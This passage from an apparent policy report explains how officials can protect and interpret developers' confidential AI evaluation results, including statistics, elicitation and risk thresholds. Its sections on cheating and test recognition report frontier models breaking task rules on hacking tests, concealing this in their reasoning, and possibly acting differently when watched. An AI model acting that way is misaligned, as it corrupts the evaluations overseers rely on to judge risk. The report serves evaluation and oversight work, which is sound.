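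Marking sensitive information interferes least with reading the results, provided the company does it precisely. Each sensitive item should have a label that gives the reason for secrecy and, where possible, an end date. If every page has the same stamp, officials can't tell what they may quote in a memo to a colleague, and the agency's lawyers can't tell which confidentiality claims the company could defend.

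The company can also limit access to named readers. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving people only the access their role requires, through temporary accounts that expire automatically. However, these limits may leave no reader with enough information to interpret the result. Someone who has the transcripts but not the description of the scaffold may attribute a failure to the model when the scaffold caused it. At least two readers should see the whole file, and at least one of them should be able to follow the technical detail. They can then check each other's interpretation, and one can continue the work if the other leaves.

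Officials can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's premises. Other industries do this with supervised reading rooms, escorts and background checks. An official in such a room can usually read a few documents carefully, but can't run their own software over 200 transcripts or look something up again when a new question comes up a week later. The company also learns which pages interested the official. These limits may be acceptable for seeing the scaffold's code, but they make a reading room a poor way to read item-level results.

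In a secure computing environment, officials can analyse files but can't copy them out. They can search and count across all the transcripts, but only with the tools the operator has installed. The system usually records who opened which file, and Charnock and colleagues list such audit trails as a safeguard. If the developer runs the system, the developer can see from these records what the officials suspect. It's better for the government or a third party to run the system and give the developer only the entries it needs to investigate a leak.

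Deletion limits how much a future leak could expose. But officials who delete the transcripts can't compare them with those of the company's next model, or go back to them after an incident to check for missed warnings. American agencies can destroy records only under approved schedules, so CAISI may be unable to promise quick deletion. As a compromise, the agency could keep the scores, the test conditions and its own notes, while the company keeps the full file for an agreed number of years. The agency could also keep a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the contents.

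All these controls take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues note that developers may not have people with the right experience. They also warn that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A nondisclosure agreement discourages deliberate leaks, but an engineer who has seen a clever way to build a scaffold will still remember it when working with another company.

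### Why evaluators need secrets too

Developers aren't the only ones with something to hide. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict with sets. Let *P* stand for what each side wants to keep private and *R* for what it requires from the other, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

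P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅.

The first and more familiar overlap is information that the company wants to hide and the official may need, including the scaffold's code in the hacking test. The second, which is easier to miss, arises because the company wants assurance that the testers are staying within agreed limits and handling its model securely. The company doesn't need to read the government's private tasks, but the obvious way to get this assurance is to watch the testers work, which would reveal them.

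A developer that knows the evaluation method may be able to distort a result even if it never sees the tasks and so can't train its model on them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software used steering position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test and changed how the car ran. A dishonest AI developer wouldn't need such software. It usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system under test, so it could supply a different version.

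Outside testers mostly reach a company's model through an interface that the company runs, so they have to send their questions to its computers. Some companies offer a setting that keeps no data, but testers have no clear way to check that it works. The organisers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test therefore gave OpenAI's o3 model only a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Testers who depend on voluntary cooperation are in a weak position to demand stronger assurances. A badly drafted legal requirement, however, could shift the risk to the company by exposing its model.

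The main objection to keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the company is that it makes tests worse. After one outside audit of its model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of that help from deeper access and more information about the model, though they would have to rediscover some things the company already knew. A government evaluator could also ask the company for general advice on elicitation, run its private tasks and record the scores before discussing its methods. The company could then point out mistakes, and the evaluator could rerun the test with fresh tasks if the mistakes were serious. Reruns use up private tasks, so evaluators need a reserve.

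### Technical ways to keep both sides' secrets

The simplest proposal in *Ensuring mutual privacy* is for a neutral intermediary to see everything, run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. For hacking tests, the intermediary would also need people with security clearances, which narrows the choice of intermediary.

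A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a company could prove that a particular model scored 12 out of 40 on a particular test without revealing the model. The existing proposals protect the developer and assume that the developer can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let the operator of an interface prove to testers that it wasn't recording their questions.

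A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that can run a program on data that the machine's owner can't read. Both sides could put their secrets in and take out only the score. An early demonstration did this, but it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator and could run only benchmarks. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy tools must become more efficient before they can work reliably on large computations. A hacking test in which a model spends millions of tokens operating other computers is much harder to run in an enclave than a list of questions.

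An official could use a perfect version of these tools to confirm which model produced the score and that nobody changed the result, but not to find out whether the company had chosen a good scaffold or whether the tasks resembled real attacks.

One modest step developers can already take is to give each version of a model an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how it works. Officials can then tell whether two results concern the same version, and whether it is the one on sale. They still have to trust the developer to use the IDs honestly until there is a cryptographic way to check them.

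### A redaction example

Suppose the company had wanted to withhold more in January than it did in its one-page account. The table below gives a less specific substitute for each sensitive detail, where a substitute exists. The details are again invented, and the scores exclude the broken task and the success that relied on a leftover answer file.

| Sensitive detail | Coarser substitute | What the official still can't check |
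|---|---|---|
| Training method | The model practised on several thousand hacking exercises. A search of its training data found none of the 40 test tasks. | Whether the search would have caught close copies |
| Computing used for training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing that matters for this score |
| Model version | Arbitrary ID, with a dated list of changes since the test | Whether the ID always refers to the same model |
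| Scaffold code | List of its tools, memory and retry rules. With a named public scaffold, the model solved 8 of 39 tasks instead of 11. | Whether a bug in the code caused some failures |
| Compute budget per attempt | 2 to 3 million tokens. Nine unsolved tasks ran out; with ten times as many tokens, the model solved four of them. | Very little |
| Prompts | One page of general instructions, the same for every task, with no hints. Paraphrase attached. | Whether the wording gave anything away |
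| Private test tasks | How the team wrote and checked them, the number of each kind, and one made-up example | Whether the real tasks are as hard as the example |
| Safeguard design | Refusal training plus filters on requests and answers. With all of them on, the model solved 3 of 39 tasks. | How hard the safeguards are to get around |
| Transcript of the success that used the answer file | **None** | Whether the model would have found the flag without the file |
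| Model's written reasoning on failed tasks | **None** | Whether the model tried its best |

Of the confidential details, the exact compute budget has the best substitute. The company can instead report that the model ran out of tokens and that a larger budget raised its score. An official needs to know this, but not whether the limit was 2.4 or 2.5 million tokens. Giving the exact limit without the longer runs would have revealed more about the company's methods and less about the model.

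For the scaffold, the company can share a second result from running the same test with a public scaffold. Anyone can examine that scaffold, so the official can see how it produced a score of 8 and that the private one added three tasks. Writing only "We used an industry-standard scaffold" would also protect the private scaffold, but the official would learn almost nothing from it. Running the test again takes some time and money, but a leak of the company's code might cost much more.

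The items in the last two rows have no substitute because any summary would contain the judgement that the official needs to check. If the company writes that its model tried hard on the failed tasks, the official can't verify that from the summary. A summary of the prompts likewise couldn't settle a dispute over whether they contained hints. The company should show these items in a reading room or a secure computing environment, and remove any working attack steps if the official's question doesn't depend on them. If the company won't allow that, the official should treat the point as unproven.

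To decide how to treat other details, the company can ask whether a very different value would change how the official reads the score. A score of 11 out of 39 would mean the same thing if the training run had used three times as much computing, so the company can leave out the exact figure. The official would read the score quite differently if the token budget had been a tenth as large, so the submission needs at least a range for that budget.

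The company should mark each removal with a visible note giving the kind of information removed and the reason, much as California requires for published documents. Because the company has an interest in choosing substitutes that make the model look good, the official could pick one or two rows, ask to see the originals on the company's premises, and compare them with the substitutes.

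## Reading the scores

After the company and the official agree on what stays hidden, the official has to work out what the score means. Some checks need only the counts in the company's one-page account, while others need item-level results, transcripts or a second run of the test.

### How much a score could change by chance

ISED gives a range of 74 to 89 percent for a model that answered 83 of 100 questions correctly. This range is a 95 percent confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95 percent of the ranges they calculated would contain the model's true success rate on questions of that kind.

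Wilson's formula is a good way to calculate the range. Here *p* is the share of successes, *n* is the number of questions, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 83 of 100, the part before the ± is 0.849, the part after it is 0.076, and the divisor is 1.038. These values give the range that ISED reported. According to NIST's *Confidence intervals*, statisticians have recommended this method for nearly all sample sizes and success rates.

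When a group has few tasks, the range of plausible success rates is very wide. The company's model solved 6 of 12 web tasks, not counting the success that relied on a leftover answer file, so its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent.

These ranges describe how the model would do on similar tasks. An official who cares only about these exact tasks can use a narrower range, because the only uncertainty is how much the model's results vary from one try to the next. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) warns that evaluators often fail to say whether they are estimating performance on the tested tasks or on similar tasks in general. An official judging a model's hacking ability nearly always wants the wider range.

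The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test in which many questions referred to the same passage, and allowing for that made the margin of error three times as large. Ten hacking tasks set on the same simulated network would likewise provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

Repeated attempts at the same task can also make a score look more precise than it is. The company's model succeeded in 36 of its 200 runs, or 18 percent. If an official treats these as 200 independent results, the range is 13 to 24 percent. But there were only 40 tasks, with five runs each. Averaging the runs for each task and calculating the range from how much the 40 averages vary gives about 8 to 28 percent, which is nearly twice as wide. More runs per task make a score more precise only up to a point, after which the company needs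 more tasks.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model answers 87 of the 100 questions. If the two scores come from separate samples of questions, the margin of error for the difference combines the uncertainty in both:

4 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.83 × 0.17/100 + 0.87 × 0.13/100) = 4 ± 10 points.

The second model could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better, so this test can't establish which model is better or whether they are equally good.

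If both models answered the same 100 questions, the official can set aside every question on which they did equally well. Suppose that leaves ten, of which the first model won three and the second won seven. If the models were equally good, each of the ten would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7–3, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1,024 = 0.34.

Equally good models would produce such a split about a third of the time, so it's weak evidence of a difference. A four-question lead can't meet the usual standard, a probability below 0.05, whatever the pattern of answers. Even if the second model correctly answered every question the first did and four more, the probability would be 0.125.

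This calculation needs item-level results for both models, and when the gap in scores is larger, those results can show whether the new model is better. The company's new model solved 11 of the 39 working tasks and its predecessor solved 5. From the totals alone, the new model could be anywhere from 2 percentage points worse to 33 better. If it solved all five of its predecessor's tasks and six more, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, which is fairly good evidence of improvement. If the new model solved nine tasks that its predecessor failed, and failed three that its predecessor solved, the p-value is 0.15. The company attached a full list of results only for the new model, so the official should ask for the predecessor's list too.

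### What failures rule out

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still have a worrying success rate. If its true success rate is *r*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance stays above 5 percent until *r* reaches about 0.14, so 20 straight failures are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The company would need about 300 straight failures to lower that limit to 1 percent.

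A low attack success rate still matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent.

However, attempts at the same task are often not independent in the way this calculation assumes. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, and the model always solves one and never solves the others. Its success rate is 5 percent per attempt, but with 50 attempts at each task it would still solve only one. The company's results show a milder version of this. If the model had an 18 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 25 of the 40 tasks with five attempts at each. It solved 12, because most of its successes were on a few tasks that it solved every time.

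The 92 percent can also be too low, because an attacker learns from failures. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback, and by 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. A hacker usually gets such feedback, because they can see whether an exploit worked. On the other hand, the 92 percent is too high for an attacker whose account is banned after three of the 50 tries.

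### How much effort went into the test

All these ranges assume that the test conditions stay the same. The company's first result on the network tasks was 0 of 9, and nobody could have predicted from that result's statistics the two successes that came with ten times as many tokens. A low score may only reflect weak elicitation, and recent measurements show that elicitation can have a large effect on scores.

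The choice of scaffold alone can change a model's score substantially. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points, or 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so scaffold design may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5's scores differed by 6 points. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder tasks.

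Starace also cites a 2025 forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 percent of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62 percent with a lot. An official who saw only the lower figure would have missed nearly half of the tasks the model could solve.

McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI measured the effect of token budgets by comparing typical published budgets with much larger ones. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* did the same for cyber tasks and expressed the results as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time.

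| Test | Token budget | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | +11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | +11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | +0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | +0.3 points |
| UK AISI's cyber tasks, best models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |

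The first four rows are averages over six models, and the gains varied a lot from model to model. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the cyber set takes people 12 hours. Even so, the company used 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the last row should make an official very cautious about the company's score.

A model with a small token budget fails tasks it could complete with a larger one, starting with the hardest. UK AISI found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. No model completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a whole network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed small budget can also make progress look slower than it is.

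A model that runs out of tokens won't always do better with more. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model regularly hit its token limit on hacking challenges, yet a much larger budget made almost no difference. The model was apparently using its tokens unproductively. An official should therefore ask for scores at several token budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower bound on the model's ability.

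This request is affordable. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, the company could repeat all 200 of its attempts for around $2,000.

Further training on similar tasks might have raised the scores again, but neither Starace nor McFadyen and colleagues tried it. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right. This suits hacking, but it overstates a model's ability on questions whose answers the user can't check.

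### Why the developer's score and the government's can differ

Suppose the model solves 11 of 39 tasks in the company's evaluation but only 6 when CAISI runs the same tasks. Different scaffolds, budgets, numbers of attempts or model versions could explain the gap, as could less obvious differences.

For example, NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running a popular coding test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI learned this only by reading transcripts the others had posted. It has since decided to run coding tests offline and to let models reach only approved websites in cyber tests.

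The government and the developer may also be running slightly different versions of the model. A company that hosts a model can compress it to save money, limit how much text it can take in, or introduce a bug. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls faults at these companies the biggest source of evaluation errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This can reveal a faulty set-up, but if a government keeps adjusting its test until the scores match, its result is no longer independent.

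Changing one thing at a time is a better way to find the cause. CAISI could first use the company's scaffold to rerun the tasks on which the two sets of results disagree. If the model now solves them, CAISI's elicitation was probably too weak. If it still fails, CAISI could match the company's budget, then ask the company to rerun the tasks on the version CAISI tested. Each side should run the disputed tasks several times, because a model that solves a task one time in five will often produce a disagreement by chance.

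### Contaminated, misgraded and saturated tests

ISED suggests using withheld questions as a control, because they can show whether a model saw the published ones in training. If a model correctly answers 80 percent of the published questions but only 55 percent of equally difficult withheld ones, its training data probably included some of the published questions or close copies. NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that uses only data developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

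Models can also look up answers during the test. Scale AI found that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced scores by about 15 percent, according to NIST's *Background: AI models can cheat on evaluations?*

Grading errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose a model truly succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, and its AI grader mistakenly passes 5 percent of failures. The reported score will be about 7 of 100, more than three times the true figure. The same grader would barely change a score of 90. An official should ask whether people checked the grader's passes and failures separately, since an overall accuracy of 95 percent could hide this problem.

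A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. A high score then gives only a lower limit on a model's ability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on UK AISI's longest narrow cyber tasks, which left the upper ends of its estimates for these models very uncertain. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Two models with the same score on a saturated test may differ greatly in ability, so an official should ask for harder tasks before concluding that a new model is no more capable than the last.

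### Models that cheat

UK AISI's July 2026 study measured how often five models cheated on capture-the-flag tasks in simulated networks. Each task had a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope or broke a rule to reach its goal, whether or not it succeeded. An AI monitor read the full record of each run. UK AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified. The monitor could still miss cases, so UK AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

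Each model had 475 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each one attempted to cheat:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
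| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the testing software for answers. UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated. Chance could easily produce the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, though it is less certain than 475 runs would suggest because the same tasks were run repeatedly.

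Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't help either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 percent.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so an official can't simply subtract them from a score. UK AISI, which reviews its transcripts, knows of no successful cheating in its published results. A developer that doesn't check may report scores that are far too high. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 public hacking challenges, with internet access and no rule against looking up answers. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without signs of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, eight of them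 with signs of cheating.

Counting every cheated pass as a failure can make the score too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task without it. Claude Opus 4.8 had 8 clean passes in that first round and 20 when the researchers told it to solve the tasks legitimately. Telling models the rules reduced attempted cheating from 33 percent of tasks to 19 percent, and a stricter warning reduced it to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

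When evaluators can't do that, the result may depend almost entirely on how they count. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Counting the runs where it cheated as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A company that reported only one of them would give a badly misleading impression, even if it reported the number accurately.

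*CheatBench* (2026) found that measured cheating also depends on the wording of the task, the tools the model may use, the grader and the scaffold. A low cheating rate in one company's test is therefore little reason to skip checking for cheating in another's.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might follow rules it would otherwise break, which would make its safeguards or general behaviour look better than they are. It might also hold back on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make the score too low.

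There is much less evidence about models recognizing tests than about models cheating on them. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often this occurred or estimate its effect on the score. The network asks evaluators to report when a model says it is being tested. It also warns that a model may notice without saying so, and that measuring this is an open research problem. Since models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, official evaluators have little reason to expect that reasoning to reveal every case of test recognition.

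The experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues offers an indirect hint that models may behave differently when told they are being monitored. Attempted cheating was lowest under the strictest prompt, which included a warning that the evaluation was "monitored for integrity". But that prompt also included a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, so the warning about monitoring may not have caused the drop.

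An official can ask the company to search its transcripts for comments by the model about being tested, and to rerun some tasks with the obvious clues removed, such as file names containing the word "evaluation". A large change would be a reason to distrust the original score. No change would be only mildly reassuring, because a capture-the-flag task looks like a test even with its files renamed.

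### Questions for the developer

- How many separate tasks is the score based on, and how many attempts did the model get at each?
- Can we see the item-level results for this model and for the one you are comparing it with?
- What did the model score at several token budgets, and was it still improving at the largest?
- Which scaffolds did you try, and what was the score with each?
- Could the model have seen the tasks in training, or found the answers online during the test?
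- How often did people check the grader, and how many wrong passes and wrong failures did they find?
- How did you look for cheating? What is the score if cheated runs count as failures, and what was it when you closed the loopholes and ran those tasks again?
- How often did the model mention being tested, and did it do better or worse in those runs?
- Where our results differ from yours, can we rerun those tasks with your scaffold?

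## Moving from scores to a judgement of risk

Suppose the official has asked those questions and now agrees with the company that its model can solve 15 of the 39 working tasks when it has enough tokens. To judge whether the model is safe to release on March 1, the official also needs to know whether it could do the same to real systems, whether it would give attackers anything they can't already get elsewhere, how many attackers the safeguards would stop, and how much risk is acceptable. The company can answer some of these questions much better than the government can, and the reverse is true of others.

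### The steps between a score and a decision

| Step | Question for the hacking test | Who knows most |
|---|---|---|
| Score to real ability | Could a model that solves these practice tasks break into systems that someone is defending? | The developer knows the model and the tasks. Government cyber agencies know how real defences differ from the practice ones. |
| Ability to help for an attacker | Who would use the model, and what could they do with it that they can't do now? | The government, from intelligence, police work and past attacks |
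| Help to harm | How many attackers would get past the refusals, filters and account bans, and what damage would they do? | The developer knows the safeguards and sees attempts at misuse. The government knows more about the likely damage. |
| Harm to decision | Is the remaining risk acceptable, and what would reduce it? | The developer knows what it could fix and what a delay would cost. The government answers to the public for the risk. |

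A rough formula shows how the steps combine. Suppose *N* groups attempt a serious cyberattack each year. Each succeeds with probability *p*₀ without the model and *p*₁ with its help, and the safeguards keep a share *b* of the groups from getting that help. The number of successful attacks that the model adds each year is then

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (1 − *b*).

If there are 100 groups, the model raises their success rate from 2 to 6 percent, and safeguards stop three-quarters of them, the model adds 100 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 1 attack a year. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from one attack every 27 years to 27 a year.

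The company can estimate *b* from its safeguard tests and the accounts it bans, but the best evidence on *N* and *p*₀ is in intelligence reports that it can't read. Without the government's help, it would have to rely on published incidents, which leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. The government would know more about the attackers, but without the company's data it would have to guess how well the safeguards work in daily use. Neither can estimate *p*₁ without knowing both the model's abilities and the obstacles that attackers face.

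Secrecy makes it hard to pool this knowledge. UK AISI said in 2024 that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might be relevant to national security. The company could break its results down by stage of attack, and officials could say which stages matter most without revealing how they know.

### Risk models and capability thresholds

UK AISI uses risk models to connect its tests to specific routes to harm, and says it can't assess risk from the results without them. A risk model for the hacking test might describe a criminal group extorting a hospital. The group has to get into one computer, spread across the network, lock the hospital's files and collect a ransom.

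Suppose intelligence agencies know that such groups can cheaply buy stolen hospital passwords but often get stuck when they try to spread across a network. The network tasks would then matter far more than the web tasks, on which the company's model did best. The model solved two of the nine working network tasks when it had more tokens. The company may not know where these groups get stuck, so it could easily have built a test with 30 web tasks and no network tasks.

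The risk model also affects how testers run an evaluation. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, UK AISI suggests using prompts that such a person would write, perhaps taken from recorded sessions with novices. If a direct test would be too dangerous, testers need a safer substitute, and experts in the field should check that it resembles the real task.

A capability threshold marks an ability that would remove a barrier for attackers or give them a new way to cause harm. UK AISI defines in advance which results would cross each threshold. It also wants tests that award partial credit, so that officials can see when a model is approaching a threshold.

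OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how a company applies its own thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws useful to attackers. It rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, the model could develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, solved 96.7 percent of OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag tasks, which put it above the High threshold. To check for Critical ability, OpenAI had the model search for flaws in widely used software, including web browsers, over several days. The model found promising flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete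 one, so OpenAI rated it High.

The biology results were harder to combine. OpenAI compared the model's scores with those of human experts at about the 80th percentile. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above that level on a virology test (55.5 percent against 31 percent) but below it on a test of fixing laboratory protocols (43.5 percent against 54 percent). OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative", and it treated the model as High overall. A less cautious developer could have pointed to the protocol test and concluded that the model was not High. A threshold that depends on several tests therefore needs a rule for combining their results.

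Developers and governments should agree on such rules before testing because the pressure to reinterpret a result is greatest just before a release, when customers are waiting and rivals may be about to launch. Officials can also change the threshold, for instance to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. If both sides have written the threshold down, a third party can tell whether either has changed it. UK AISI does part of this by "preregistering" its evaluations. Before it receives a model, it writes and reviews the methods, baselines, scoring rules and likely headline statements. It finalises the prompts later because testers have to adapt them to the model.

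The company in the hacking example set a trigger in advance, at 20 of 40 tasks, but without a token budget or a risk model. It could instead have agreed with CAISI that if the model solved two network tasks with safeguards off and 25 million tokens per attempt, outside testers would spend four more weeks testing the safeguards before release. With only nine working network tasks, they would want to set the trigger well below the level of capability they fear, because a more capable model could easily score low by chance.

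The main drawback of fixing thresholds early is that they may turn out to be wrong, for example because a new defence means that a once-alarming score no longer indicates danger. Officials and developers should therefore be able to depart from a threshold, provided they record their reasons. UK AISI expects test results to change its risk models. Such changes would be best made between evaluations of different AI models, since a threshold changed after a result is known gives little protection against wishful thinking.

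### The assumptions behind a claim of safety

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Under their proposal, developers would publish the assumptions and justifications, except where that would help attackers, and outside experts would review them.

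A claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a test rests on three main assumptions. The first is that the developer has considered every important route to harm. The second is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous tasks they stand in for. The third is that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

A low score is reassuring only if an attacker would need the tested ability and could not substitute another. The company's model might fail every network task and still write emails that trick hospital staff into giving away their passwords. The concern with a high score is that people with access to the ability could do real damage. That needs separate evidence, because a model can pass a test and still be of little practical use to an attacker.

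Developers also use today's tests to predict whether the next model will be dangerous, which requires more assumptions. The most important is that a simpler "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for testers to notice it and stop. Developers also assume they can foresee new routes to harm, choose good tests of the precursor abilities, bring those abilities out fully, track everything that makes models more capable, and use all of this to forecast accurately.

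Barnett and Thiergart think developers could justify some of these assumptions when the danger is human misuse. Testers can consult experts on the likely attackers and work with fewer restrictions than those attackers would face. The assumptions are much harder to defend when a model might cause harm on its own initiative, because it could deliberately do badly on the test or find methods that people wouldn't think of. Barnett and Thiergart also say that nobody can yet show that warning signs will come first, or predict how far ahead they would come.

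Even so, Barnett and Thiergart propose that high-risk development should stop unless reviewers judge that the assumptions very probably hold. The obvious objection is that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict regulator might have to halt development whatever the tests found. A lenient regulator might accept weak justifications to avoid a halt, which would give the public false, expert-endorsed assurance. Barnett and Thiergart would accept the halt. They still want developers to run evaluations even when developers can't defend the assumptions, but not to present the results as proof of safety.

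*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible standard, in which the evidence required depends on how severe and reversible an error would be and what alternatives exist. By that standard, a company that lets 20 known organisations use a model through its own servers would need less evidence than one that publishes the model for anyone to download, because only the first company can withdraw access. This seems more practical than a general halt, although it gives regulators more discretion. The paper also warns that completing a documentation checklist doesn't show that a claim is valid.

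Declaring assumptions would improve a confidential submission even if no law attached a penalty to them. The company could list each assumption behind its hacking result, the evidence for it, and what would prove it wrong. It would probably have to write that it had no evidence that the practice networks resemble real ones, but CAISI might be able to find a government expert to check.

### A test of whether models help novices

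Biology offers some rare direct evidence on whether a model's ability helps a person. By mid-2025, the best models were beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent on the harder format of the virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited averaged 22 percent, according to OpenAI's system card.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped people do the work in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety classifiers off. Participants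 received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no protocols or instruction in laboratory technique.

The five tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants measured small amounts of liquid, grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA, produced a virus that scientists use to carry genes, and measured RNA. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

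Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, measured by how many people reached each one. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

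The participants' conversations with the models help explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photo to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a hand technique by watching someone do it.

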